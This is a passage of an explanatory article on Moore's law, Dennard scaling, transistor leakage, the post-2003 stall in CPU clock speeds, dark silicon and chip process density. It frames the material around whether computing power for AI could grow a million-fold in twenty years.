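# Has Moore's Law Slowed, and Could Computing Power Grow a Million-Fold in Twenty Years?

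## 1965 to 2003: Moore's law and the measures of computing power

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965, and chip makers kept roughly to his schedule for decades. For most of that time chips also became faster, cheaper per computation and more energy-efficient, so people came to use "Moore's law" loosely for all of these gains. Since about 2003 the gains have no longer kept pace with one another. Progress slowed first in the central processors of ordinary computers and later in the cost of a transistor, while the graphics processors that run AI have kept improving quickly. Whether Moore's law has slowed therefore depends on which gain one means, and so does whether computing power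 could grow a million-fold in twenty years without a change of technology.

AI forecasters ask about the million-fold figure because developers have made much of their progress by using more arithmetic to train large models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it does its task well. One common way to forecast AI is to estimate how much arithmetic a system with some ability would need, and then when someone could afford that much. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of hardware improvement. For a system that needs a million times more arithmetic than a developer's budget buys today, the wait is twenty years if the amount a fixed budget buys doubles every year, and sixty years if it doubles every three.

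### Transistors, chips and operations

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on its gate turns the current between its source and drain on or off. Engineers wire transistors into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is one piece of silicon that carries many transistors and their wiring. Nearly all present chips use a silicon transistor technology called CMOS. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, compares making chips to printing. A factory projects patterns of light onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and uses light and gases together to deposit material in some places and etch it away in others. It then cuts the wafer into chips. Printing a chip with a thousand components takes no longer than printing one with ten, which explains much of the industry's economics.

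A central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's programs. It carries out instructions more or less in order, and its designers use most of the transistors to make this fast. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does the same simple operation on many numbers at once. Video games created the demand for GPUs because, as Brooks recounts, CPUs could not draw moving scenes fast enough, even while they improved on schedule. GPUs also suit the training of AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

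Both kinds of chip have a clock, an electrical signal that ticks at a steady rate, and their circuits advance one step at each tick. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks per second. Transistors that switch faster allow a faster clock, though a chip can also gain speed by doing more at each tick.

The usual unit of computing speed for AI is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is stored as a few digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one addition or multiplication of two such numbers counts as one operation. A chip with 1,000 arithmetic units that each finish one operation per tick of a 1 GHz clock has a peak speed of a trillion FLOP/s. A FLOP/s figure should be given with its precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and FP4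 uses 4, which can represent at most sixteen values. Using fewer bits reduces the circuitry and energy needed for each operation but makes the result less exact.

Peak speed also overstates real performance, because real programs leave many of the units idle while they wait for data. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes peak rate as a computer's speed "when it is doing nothing". Engineers therefore prefer to measure CPUs with benchmarks, which time a fixed set of realistic programs. The best known come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC).

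### Five things that "computing power" can mean

| Measure | Unit | Ways to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | a count | smaller transistors, larger chips |
| Speed per chip | FLOP/s at a stated precision, or a benchmark score | more transistors at work, a faster clock, lower precision |
| Performance per dollar | FLOP/s divided by the chip's price, adjusted for inflation | faster chips, cheaper manufacture, lower profit margins |
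| Energy efficiency | operations per joule, which equals FLOP/s per watt | smaller transistors, lower voltage, lower precision |
| Total compute | FLOP/s of many chips together | any gain in speed per chip, or simply more chips |

The five measures can change independently. A manufacturer that makes a chip twice as large doubles the transistor count, but the chip then costs at least twice as much and draws about twice the power, so performance per dollar and energy efficiency don't improve. A company that buys ten times as many chips has ten times the total compute without any technical progress. Moving from FP32 to FP16 raises a chip's FLOP/s on the same silicon, provided the program tolerates lower precision.

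These measures also matter to different people. Speed determines whether a computation is useful at all. The National Research Council gives the example of a forecast of tomorrow's weather, which is worthless if it takes 24 hours to compute and valuable if it takes 12. Performance per dollar determines who can afford the computation. Nobody ran spreadsheets on million-dollar mainframes, for example. Energy efficiency matters most to data center owners with a limited electricity supply.

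A million-fold rise in total compute is a much weaker claim than a million-fold rise in any of the other four measures. Buying 10,000 times as many chips, each 100 times faster, would achieve it, though the chips and electricity would cost far more.

### From doubling times to twenty-year growth

If a quantity doubles every T years, it doubles 20/T times in twenty years, and so grows by a factor of 2^(20/T).

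| Doubling time T | Growth per year | Growth over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 26% | about 100-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | about 1,000-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | about 10,000-fold |
| 1 year | 100% | about 1,000,000-fold |

Moore's law at its familiar pace, a doubling every two years, gives a thousand-fold increase in two decades. A million-fold increase in that time requires a doubling every year. Moore's first prediction, in 1965, was for that yearly pace, but only for the ten years to 1975. Halving the doubling time squares the growth over a given period, so a forecast that assumes one year instead of two is a thousand times higher after twenty years.

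### Moore's claims of 1965 and 1975

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), published in the trade magazine *Electronics*, is mainly about cost. Moore observed that doubling the number of components on a simple chip nearly halves the cost of each one, because the piece of silicon and the package stay the same. But each added component makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the chip, so the share of working chips (the yield) falls, and past some point the cost per component rises again. At any given time, some number of components therefore minimizes the cost per component.

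In 1965, the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. Moore expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. The 1970 chip would then hold twenty times as many components as the 1965 chip and cost only about twice as much to make. The number had roughly doubled every year so far, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

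The first version of the law was a claim about the most economical size of a chip, measured in components, which include resistors and other parts as well as transistors. Later usage kept the doubling but dropped the economics and the component count, though Intel's *Press Kit* on the law still says that transistor counts double every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

The forecast rested on little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore had first drawn the line through five points in an internal Fairchild paper. Brooks counts only four real points on the published chart, because the 1959 point represents a single component from before the integrated circuit existed. The other four are 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for 1962 to 1965. Ten more doublings of 64 give 65,536, which is the source of the forecast's 65,000.

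Moore checked that there was no physical obstacle to putting 65,000 components on a chip. Existing methods could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or a quarter of a million to the square inch, so 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of a square inch. He thought better yields would take engineering effort but no new science. He argued that heat would not be an obstacle either, because a chip is flat and has a cooling surface close to every source of heat, whereas a standard computer shrunk to the volume of its components alone would "glow brightly". Most of the power goes into charging wires and other parts that hold electric charge, and Moore stated without derivation that shrinking them makes it possible to run a circuit faster at the same power per unit of area.

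Ten years later, by then at Intel, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the record apart. On the yearly doubling, complexity had grown about 65,000-fold between the first planar transistor of 1959 and a memory chip of 1975 with 16,384 bits. He split that growth into three causes:

- Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20.
- Finer lines and spacings contributed about 32. The circuits of 1961 had lines 25 micrometres wide, and the 1975 chip had lines of 5.
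- The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, chiefly ways to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring.

Cleverness, the largest contribution, was nearly used up. Moore allowed at most another factor of four from it, because the design of the 1975 memory chip was already close to the densest practical packing. He saw no such limit ahead for chip area or line width, at least until lines reached about a micrometre. With cleverness running out, he expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this estimate, since area and line width together account for a 640-fold gain over sixteen years, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

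This was the first slowdown of Moore's law, and Moore announced it himself. His reasoning was also better than in the 1965 forecast, because he gave causes that can be checked separately. Neither paper contains the popular version of the law, in which computing performance doubles every 18 months, though that rate is close to the growth in transistor counts. *Computer Architecture* (2012), the standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, puts the growth in transistor density at about 35% a year and the growth in chip area at 10% to 20%, which together double the number of transistors on a chip every 18 to 24 months.

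### Dennard scaling

Moore's count of components doesn't show how fast each transistor switches or how much heat it gives off. If heat doubled whenever the number of transistors did, chips would soon be impossible to cool. IBM had a group working on these problems. Dennard (1981) recalled that the company organised it in 1970 to take advantage of coming advances in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) gave the group's rules for shrinking the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in CMOS chips.

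If a transistor is made shorter and nothing else changes, the electrical influence of the drain spreads under the gate, and the transistor turns on at too low a voltage. Dennard and colleagues avoided this by keeping the electric field inside the transistor the same at every size. They divided the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by the same factor k. They also multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms, which give the silicon its electrical properties, by k.

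1. **Field.** The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by k, so the field is unchanged, and electrons move through the transistor at the same speed as before.
2. **Capacitance.** The gate and the silicon under it form a capacitor, a store of charge. Its capacitance C, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
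3. **Current.** Each unit of gate area holds the same number of moving electrons as before, and they travel at the same speed, so the current per unit of width is unchanged. The width falls by k, so the current I falls by k.
4. **Delay.** To switch the next transistor, the current has to deliver a charge of C × V, which takes a time C × V / I. The two factors on top each fall by k and the one below falls by k, so the delay falls by k. The clock can run k times faster.
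5. **Power per transistor.** Power is voltage times current, V × I. Both fall by k, so power falls by k².
6. **Power per area.** The area of the transistor also falls by k². The two changes cancel, and the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

The usual formula for the power of a switching transistor gives the same result. Power is proportional to C × V² × f, where f is the number of switchings per second. C falls by a factor of k, V² falls by k² and f rises by k, so the power falls by k². The energy of a single switching, C × V², falls by k³.

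Engineers usually use a k of about 1.4, roughly the square root of 2, because dividing a transistor's lengths by it roughly halves the transistor's area. Each such step corresponds to one process generation, or node, in chip manufacturing.

| Quantity | Rule | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Current | 1/k | 0.71 |
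| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 (clock 1.4 times faster) |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switching | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Switchings per second per unit of area | k³ | 2.7 |

Each generation thus gives a chip of the same size twice as many transistors, lets each run 40% faster, and adds no heat. Speed per chip and energy efficiency both rise about 2.7-fold, and performance per dollar rises by the same factor if the finished silicon costs about the same per square millimetre. Dennard and colleagues wrote that the cooling problem is "essentially unchanged" however many more circuits a designer puts on the chip. Four of the five measures of computing power improved together in these decades largely because of the scaling shown in this table.

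The last row also gives a benchmark for the million-fold question. Under perfect Dennard scaling, ten generations in twenty years would multiply the switchings per second on a given area by 2^15, or about 33,000, which is roughly one-thirtieth of a million. To reach a million by this rule alone, manufacturers would need a new generation every 18 months for twenty years. Larger chips or cleverer designs could make up some of the difference.

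Dennard and colleagues tested the scaling rules with a large factor, k = 5. They compared a conventional transistor, with a channel about 5 micrometres long and an insulator 1,000 ångströms thick, with one of 1 micrometre and 200 ångströms. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five for the smaller device, the two sets of measured curves looked much alike. The threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, also fell by a factor of five. They attributed the exactness of one match to chance, because they could not measure the channel length precisely. More accurate data showed that electrons moved about 10% less freely in the smaller device.

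Dennard and colleagues also acknowledged that some parts of a circuit, including wires, do not improve with scaling. When a wire's length, width and thickness all shrink by a factor of k, its resistance rises by a factor of k, so a signal takes as long to cross it as before, while the transistors at either end are faster. The current per unit of cross-section also rises by a factor of k, which threatens the wire's reliability. They thought designers could get round both problems in fast circuits, for instance by widening the lines that carry power.

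Leakage was the more serious exception. Below its threshold voltage, a transistor still conducts some current, which falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature but not on the transistor's size. Lowering the threshold leaves a smaller voltage range over which the current can fall, so more leaks through when the transistor is supposedly off. Dennard and colleagues considered also dividing the absolute temperature by k, which for k = 5 would mean running chips at around 60 kelvin. They rejected this because cold silicon conducts so much better that the scaling rule for current would no longer hold. In 1974 leakage worried them mainly in memory chips. It later helped to end Dennard scaling, and heat has limited clock speeds since about 2003.

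Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard's rules, because a chip that kept gaining transistors and producing more heat would eventually melt. That is right for chips on which all the transistors switch at ever higher speeds. But designers can also limit heat by holding the clock speed constant, and transistor counts kept rising this way after 2003.

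### CPU speed up to 2003

Intel's processors show how the gains combined in practice. The figures come from *Computer Architecture*, and the last column gives the best-case speed in millions of instructions per second.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Clock (MHz) | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | 47 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 43 | 16 | 6 |
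| 80486 | 1989 | 1,200,000 | 81 | 25 | 25 |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3,100,000 | 90 | 66 | 132 |
| Pentium Pro | 1997 | 5,500,000 | 308 | 200 | 600 |
| Pentium 4 | 2001 | 42,000,000 | 217 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

Over nineteen years the transistor count rose about 310-fold, doubling every 2.3 years, and peak speed rose 2,250-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. The clock became 120 times faster. Transistors per square millimetre increased 68-fold, so each transistor became roughly an eighth as long and as wide, and Dennard's rules would predict a clock only about eight times faster.

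Most of the other factor of fifteen came from design. Engineers split the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps, a technique called pipelining, so that less of it had to be done in each tick. An instruction took 6 ticks to get through the 80286 and 22 to get through the Pentium 4. Designers also made chips work on several instructions at once. The 80286 finished one instruction about every six ticks, while the Pentium 4 could finish at best three per tick.

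Raising clock speeds this quickly made chips hotter. The first microprocessors used less than a watt and the 80386 about two watts, and power kept rising with each generation because the extra transistors and faster switching outweighed the savings from lower capacitance and voltage. Designers could have had the constant heat in Dennard's table if they had raised the clock only as fast as his rules provided.

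Benchmarked CPU performance grew about 25% a year until the mid-1980s and about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, according to Hennessy and Patterson's *Computer Architecture*. Growth of 52% a year over those 17 years amounts to a gain of roughly 1,200-fold. Clock speed rose from 16.7 MHz in 1986 to 3,200 MHz in 2003, which accounts for about 190-fold of the gain. The remaining factor of about six came from doing more work per clock cycle. Hennessy and Patterson also estimate that better manufacturing and circuits would have delivered 35% a year without new processor designs. At that rate, the best CPUs in 2003 would have been 7.5 times slower than they were. The National Research Council found similar growth in two SPEC suites, at more than 50% a year until about 2004.

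At 52 per cent a year, CPU speed doubled every 20 months. Had that rate lasted twenty years instead of seventeen, speed would have grown about 4,300-fold, which is some 230 times less than a million-fold. A million-fold increase in speed per chip over two decades would therefore require much faster growth than CPUs achieved in their fastest sustained period, when heat was not yet an obstacle.

Performance per dollar also improved greatly, though the evidence is looser. According to *Computer Architecture*, a mobile computer that cost less than $500 around 2011 outperformed a machine that cost $1 million in 1985. That is at least a 2,000-fold gain, or eleven doublings in about 26 years. The full gain was larger, because the newer machine was also faster and adjusting for inflation would widen the price gap. The comparison is between whole computers, whose prices include much besides the chip.

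Observers around 2000 had several reasons to expect computing power to keep growing rapidly. Ian Fisk, co-director of a scientific computing group at the Flatiron Institute, recalls in the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* that before the turn of the millennium, a scientist who wanted a computer more than twice as fast only had to wait two years. Laboratories often retired their systems after three years, because new equipment could be four times faster while using the same power. Ray Kurzweil and others also argued that the growth of the microprocessor era continued an exponential trend that ran through the whole twentieth century.

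The industry had also organised itself around the schedule, which helped to make it come true. In Brooks's example, every maker of memory chips with 16K bits (16,384) knew when customers would expect 64K, and so when to have samples ready. A company designing a desktop machine could look up what memory, disks and processors would be on sale two years later and plan around them. This made it harder for other kinds of computer to compete. Brooks lists the Lisp Machine, the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation computer project. In each case, ordinary processors soon caught up and ran the new ideas better in software.

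These were good reasons to expect effort and investment to continue, but they had little to do with physics. The physical case for ever faster clocks depended on Dennard's rules, which worked only as long as engineers could keep lowering the voltage.

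## 2003 to 2012: heat stops clock speeds and CPU gains slow

A CMOS chip's supply voltage drives current through its circuits, and its threshold voltage is the voltage at which its transistors turn on. Transistors switch quickly only if the supply voltage is well above the threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too. They could do this for about thirty years because transistors leaked almost no current when off. By about 2003 the leakage had become large enough to matter, and lowering the threshold further would have multiplied it.

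### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is off has an energy barrier between its source and its drain. The gate voltage sets the height of the barrier, and most electrons in the source have too little energy to cross it. But heat gives electrons a wide spread of energies, and a few always get over. The size of the leakage follows from thermodynamics:

1. The share of electrons with enough energy to cross a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/k_BT). Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a temperature into an energy.
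2. Taking ΔV off the threshold voltage lowers the barrier in a switched-off transistor by at most q × ΔV, where q is the charge of an electron. The leakage then grows by a factor of e^(qΔV/k_BT).
3. This factor equals ten when qΔV/k_BT equals the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. A tenfold rise therefore takes a ΔV of 2.3 × k_BT/q.
4. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, k_BT/q is 26 millivolts, and 2.3 × 26 is about 60 millivolts.

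In an ideal transistor at room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten. Real gates control the barrier imperfectly, which raises the figure to about 80 millivolts, or about 100 in a chip running at 100 °C. A higher figure is worse because the transistor needs a higher threshold to shut off equally well. Shrinking the transistor does not help, because the formula does not include its size. Cheung, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that engineers generally treat 60 millivolts as a fundamental limit, though he argues that a different kind of source could get below it.

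*Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) described Intel's technology of the time, which had a threshold voltage of 0.45 volts. Two generations of scaling by Dennard's rules, at k = 1.4, would have cut that to 0.23 volts and multiplied a hot chip's leakage about 160-fold. Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research, assumed a gentler cut of 15% per generation, but still found that leakage power would grow about fivefold each generation while switching power stayed the same. At that rate, leakage power that starts at 1% of switching power overtakes it in three generations.

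Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, estimated how low the threshold voltage could go. On a chip with 100 million transistors, each switched-off transistor can leak at most a few tens of nanoamperes if the chip's total leakage is to stay within a few amperes. The threshold voltage must therefore be at least about 0.2 volts at 100 °C, and the supply voltage at least about 1 volt.

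The insulating layer under the gate was also nearing its minimum thickness. Dennard's rules make it thinner in each generation, and a transistor with a channel of 100 nanometres needed a layer about 3 nanometres thick, only a few layers of atoms. Electrons can pass through a barrier this thin by quantum tunnelling, and lowering the voltage hardly reduces the resulting current. Taur put the practical limit at 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres. In 2004 Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said that "classical scaling is dead", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*.

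For years, voltage had fallen more slowly than Dennard's rules required. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) found in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that it had fallen only with the square root of the transistor's length, partly because designers kept a 5-volt supply for as long as they could. This is one reason processors kept getting hotter before 2003. The reductions stopped with the 90-nanometre generation, at a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Cutting the supply and threshold voltages further would have raised a chip's total power for the same performance, because the extra leakage outweighed the saving in switching.

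### The heat from a fixed voltage

The table repeats the earlier calculation of C × V² × f for one generation with k = 1.4 and adds two cases in which the voltage stays constant.

| Quantity | Voltage falls, clock rises (Dennard) | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
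| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switching | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the voltage stays fixed while the clock speed rises, each transistor uses as much power as in the previous generation, but twice as many fit on every square millimetre. The heat per unit of area doubles each generation, so Dennard and colleagues projected a fourfold rise over two generations. Keeping the clock speed constant slows the rise to 40% per generation. To avoid any extra heat, a designer must also leave a growing share of the transistors idle, or run them all more slowly.

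The last row matters most for long-run growth. If the heat per square millimetre cannot rise, the number of switchings per second can grow only as fast as the energy of each one falls. That is 1.4-fold per generation at a fixed voltage, against 2.7-fold under Dennard's rules. Over ten generations, the result is about 32-fold growth instead of about 33,000-fold. At the slower rate, a million-fold increase takes forty generations, or eighty years at two years each. Real chips have done better because voltage still fell slightly and designers found ways to get more work from each switching.

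### The warnings and Intel's change of course

All the electrical power that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which the cooling system has to remove at the same rate. Borkar calculated in 1999 that Intel's chips had passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate some generations earlier. He projected what would happen if clock speed kept doubling and chips kept growing 25% in each generation. A 100-watt processor in 1999 would become one of about 2,000 watts in 2010 if the voltage kept falling, and about 10,000 watts if it did not. These figures left out leakage, which grows with temperature. He recommended keeping chips small, at about 15 millimetres on a side for 100 watts.

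Borkar had projected a 2,000-watt processor if designers carried on as before. Nobody built one, because designers gave up on raising clock speeds. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2008 was rated at 130 watts.

In May 2004 Intel dropped Tejas, the planned successor to its then-current Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. It moved its dual-core designs, which put two processors on one chip, forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. Accounts of the reason differ. IT World Canada quoted an Intel spokesperson who denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had played any part, although other reports said the cancelled chips drew even more power than the Pentium 4. The New York Times, excerpted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), wrote that Intel had publicly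 acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". The Times account fits better with what Intel did next.

In September 2004, Intel's president, Paul Otellini, was still promising "gigahertz over time" (*Keynote Transcript*, 2004). In the same speech, he told developers that megahertz had been a surrogate for performance for two decades, and that Intel would dedicate all its future designs to several cores. He expected dual-core chips to make up over 40% of Intel's desktop shipments by the end of 2006. Five weeks after the speech, Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium 4. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) reported that the company would stay at 3.8 GHz and instead double the chip's cache, the fast memory beside the processor, to 2 megabytes. The cancellation ended a 25-year run in which the clock speed of Intel's PC chips rose more than 750-fold from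 5 MHz in 1979 (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*), doubling about every 2.6 years.

### Several cores and Amdahl's law

A core is a complete processor that can run a program on its own. Two slow cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power, because a slower clock also allows a lower voltage. Suppose clock speed has to fall in proportion to voltage, and a designer cuts both by 20%. Power is proportional to voltage squared times clock speed, so each core uses 0.8³, or 51%, of the original power. Two such cores use about as much power as the single fast one did and complete 1.6 times as many clock cycles per second. The gain shrinks once the supply voltage gets close to the transistors' threshold voltage, where speed drops steeply.

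The cores can use those extra cycles only if the programmer can divide the work between them. Gene Amdahl set out the resulting limit in 1967. If a fraction f of a program's running time can be spread over N cores, and the rest has to run on one, the program speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N).

If a program needs 100 minutes on one core, and 90 of those minutes of work can be divided perfectly among cores, then on ten cores the divisible part takes 9 minutes and the rest still takes 10, for a total of 19 minutes and a speedup of 5.3. On a hundred cores the program takes 10.9 minutes, a speedup of 9.2. No number of cores can get it below 10 minutes. Going from ten cores to a hundred less than doubles the speed, and all those cores need silicon and power.

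Under Dennard scaling, old programs sped up without any change. After 2004, the gains went to programs that could be rewritten to run in parallel, and many could not. In PARSEC, a set of twelve programs that computer scientists use as examples of highly parallel work, the share of the work that can be divided among cores ranges from 75% to 99.99%. At 75%, extra cores can give at most a fourfold speedup.

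### Dark silicon

In 2006 Dennard and colleagues were fairly hopeful about this path. They calculated that after two more generations, designers could put four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32% faster, with no increase in total power. To achieve this, engineers would have to keep cutting the voltage modestly and make transistors more alike. Manufacturing at the time produced chips whose leakage varied tenfold, so designers had to set every threshold voltage high enough for the leakiest ones.

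Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues reached a much gloomier result five years later in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011). In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Esmaeilzadeh defined dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power limits.

The forecast combined three models. The first projected how transistors would change over the five generations from 45 to 8 nanometres. It had two versions, one from the industry's joint roadmap and a more cautious one from Borkar. In Borkar's version, voltage would fall by only 16% over the five generations, whereas Dennard's rules call for a drop of more than 80%.

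The second model described how much power and area a faster core needs. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues collected data on 152 real processors and drew a curve through the best designs at 45 nanometres. On that curve, doubling a core's score on the SPEC benchmark from 20 to 40 raises its power from about 10 watts to about 30 and its area from about 14 square millimetres to about 33.

The third model estimated how fast a chip with many such cores would run the PARSEC programs, accounting for memory delays and Amdahl's law. It covered CPU-like designs, with a few strong cores, and GPU-like designs, with many weak ones. The researchers limited the cores on every chip to 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, matching a quad-core Intel processor of 2008. They added cores until the chip reached either limit, or until doubling the number of cores would have raised performance by less than 10%, and counted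 any remaining area as dark.

With the roadmap's figures, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average program would run 7.9 times faster by 2024 than on the 2008 chip. With the cautious figures, which assumed chips would reach 8 nanometres in 2018, it would run 3.7 times faster. Doubling performance in each of the five generations would have made it 32 times faster.

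Power was only part of the cause. Even with a limit of 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs gained no more than tenfold, because they could not use more cores. Extra cores would therefore have been useless on much of the "dark" area. By contrast, ray tracing, a way of drawing realistic images, splits very well across cores, and its best design had 4,864 of them and left only 8% of the chip dark.

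Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) objected within months in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. The table above supports at least part of their title. At a fixed voltage, a designer can hold the heat constant by powering half of the transistors at a faster clock or all of them at a slower one, and both give the same 1.4-fold gain in switchings per second. The slower clock also allows a lower voltage, which saves more power. The power limit remains even when designers avoid dark silicon.

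The forecast has a mixed record. The larger speedup of 7.9 assumed clock speeds based on the roadmap's transistors, including 11.8 GHz for one Intel design at 8 nanometres. CPUs never came near this, and Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had suspected the assumption would fail. The cautious version, with clocks rising 34% over five generations, was much closer. The share of a chip that must stay dark is harder to check from outside, because designers respond to the same limit with slower clocks, larger caches or smaller chips. Their warning that Moore's law might end within three to five years, once extra transistors stopped being useful, was wrong, since makers went on to 14 and then 7 nanometres. Their claim that the limit holds for any design also depends on the choice of programs. AI training can be split into parallel work about as well as ray tracing can, and GPUs have kept getting faster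 at it.

### CPU performance from 2003 to 2023

The best CPU of 2003 in Hennessy and Patterson's series ran at 3.2 GHz, and Intel's quad-core chip of 2008 ran at the same speed after three more generations of transistor shrinking. Later desktop chips have had higher clock speeds, but none has reached twice the 3.8 GHz of the 2004 Pentium 4. If clock speed had kept rising 1.4-fold every two years, as under Dennard scaling, a 2023 chip would have run at about 100 GHz.

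CPUs still improved, because designers used the extra transistors in other ways. They added instructions that do more work per tick, and larger caches that shorten the wait for data. Simon Fraser University lecture slides, which follow a later edition of *Computer Architecture*, give these growth rates for the best CPUs on SPEC's integer benchmarks:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
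| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 20 months |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| From 2011 | 12% | 6 years |
| Most recent years in the series | 3–4% | about 20 years |

CPU performance grew 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, a 5.2-fold gain. The gain over the next twelve years depends on when growth fell from 12% to about 3.5% a year, and on whether it stayed that low until 2023. The total gain from 2003 to 2023 is about 20-fold if growth never fell, 11-fold if it fell in 2015, and about 8-fold if it fell in 2011. Twenty years at the earlier rate of 52% would have given about 4,300-fold, so CPUs in 2023 were a few hundred times slower than the earlier trend implied. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of Stanford University slides from January 2026, Hennessy says CPU performance flatlined in about 2012. That date is a little early by his own series, since growth of 12% a year is slow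 but not flat.

These benchmarks mainly test how quickly a chip finishes one program, so extra cores raise the scores only a little. Fisk's article for the Simons Foundation, from around 2020, mentions chips with as many as 32 cores, and server makers have since used more. Even if a program could use a hundred cores perfectly, and each core had gained 11-fold, the total gain would be 1,100-fold, about a quarter of what a single-core program would have gained under the old trend. Real gains are smaller, because chips with many cores usually run each one more slowly to stay within their power limit. Fisk notes that, core for core, a good laptop can now beat a cluster node on some problems. Clusters are also replaced less often than they were, and makers now often sell them with five years of support.

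CPUs gained so little from billions of extra transistors partly because they use most of their energy on work other than arithmetic. According to Hennessy's slides, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while scheduling and controlling a single instruction takes a CPU 20 to 40. While Dennard scaling lasted, designers could accept this overhead because every generation reduced the energy it required. Under a fixed power limit, a chip can do much more arithmetic if it uses one instruction for many operations, as a GPU does.

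## From 2012: transistor density and cost in each new process generation

Chip makers kept shrinking transistors after clock speeds stopped rising. In 2012 Intel's newest chips came from its 22-nanometre process. In late 2026 the newest chips come from processes such as N2 and 18A, whose names stand for 2 and 1.8 nanometres. Each new process has fitted more transistors onto a square millimetre than the last, but the gains have become smaller or taken longer to arrive, and a new process no longer reliably makes transistors cheaper.

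Three companies make the densest chips. Intel has mostly manufactured its own designs, while TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea run foundries, factories that make chips for other companies. TSMC makes Nvidia's leading GPUs.

### What a process generation changes

A manufacturing process is a set of machines, materials and steps, with rules for how small and how close together designers may draw each part of a circuit. Designers usually assemble a chip from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that sit side by side in rows. The area of a cell depends mainly on the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next along the row, and the cell height, which is the distance from one row to the next.

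Process names once gave a real length. According to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), each generation made the smallest printable feature 30% shorter. The names still fall by about that much each time (10, 7, 5), but the lengths now shrink less. *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, by Angstronomics, gives a gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a cell height of 210 nanometres for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, N5, measured on microscope images of an Apple phone chip. On the 7-nanometre process, N7, they were 57 and 240. The same name can also mean different densities at different makers. Intel's 10-nanometre process is nearly twice as dense as TSMC's 10-nanometre process and slightly denser than N7.

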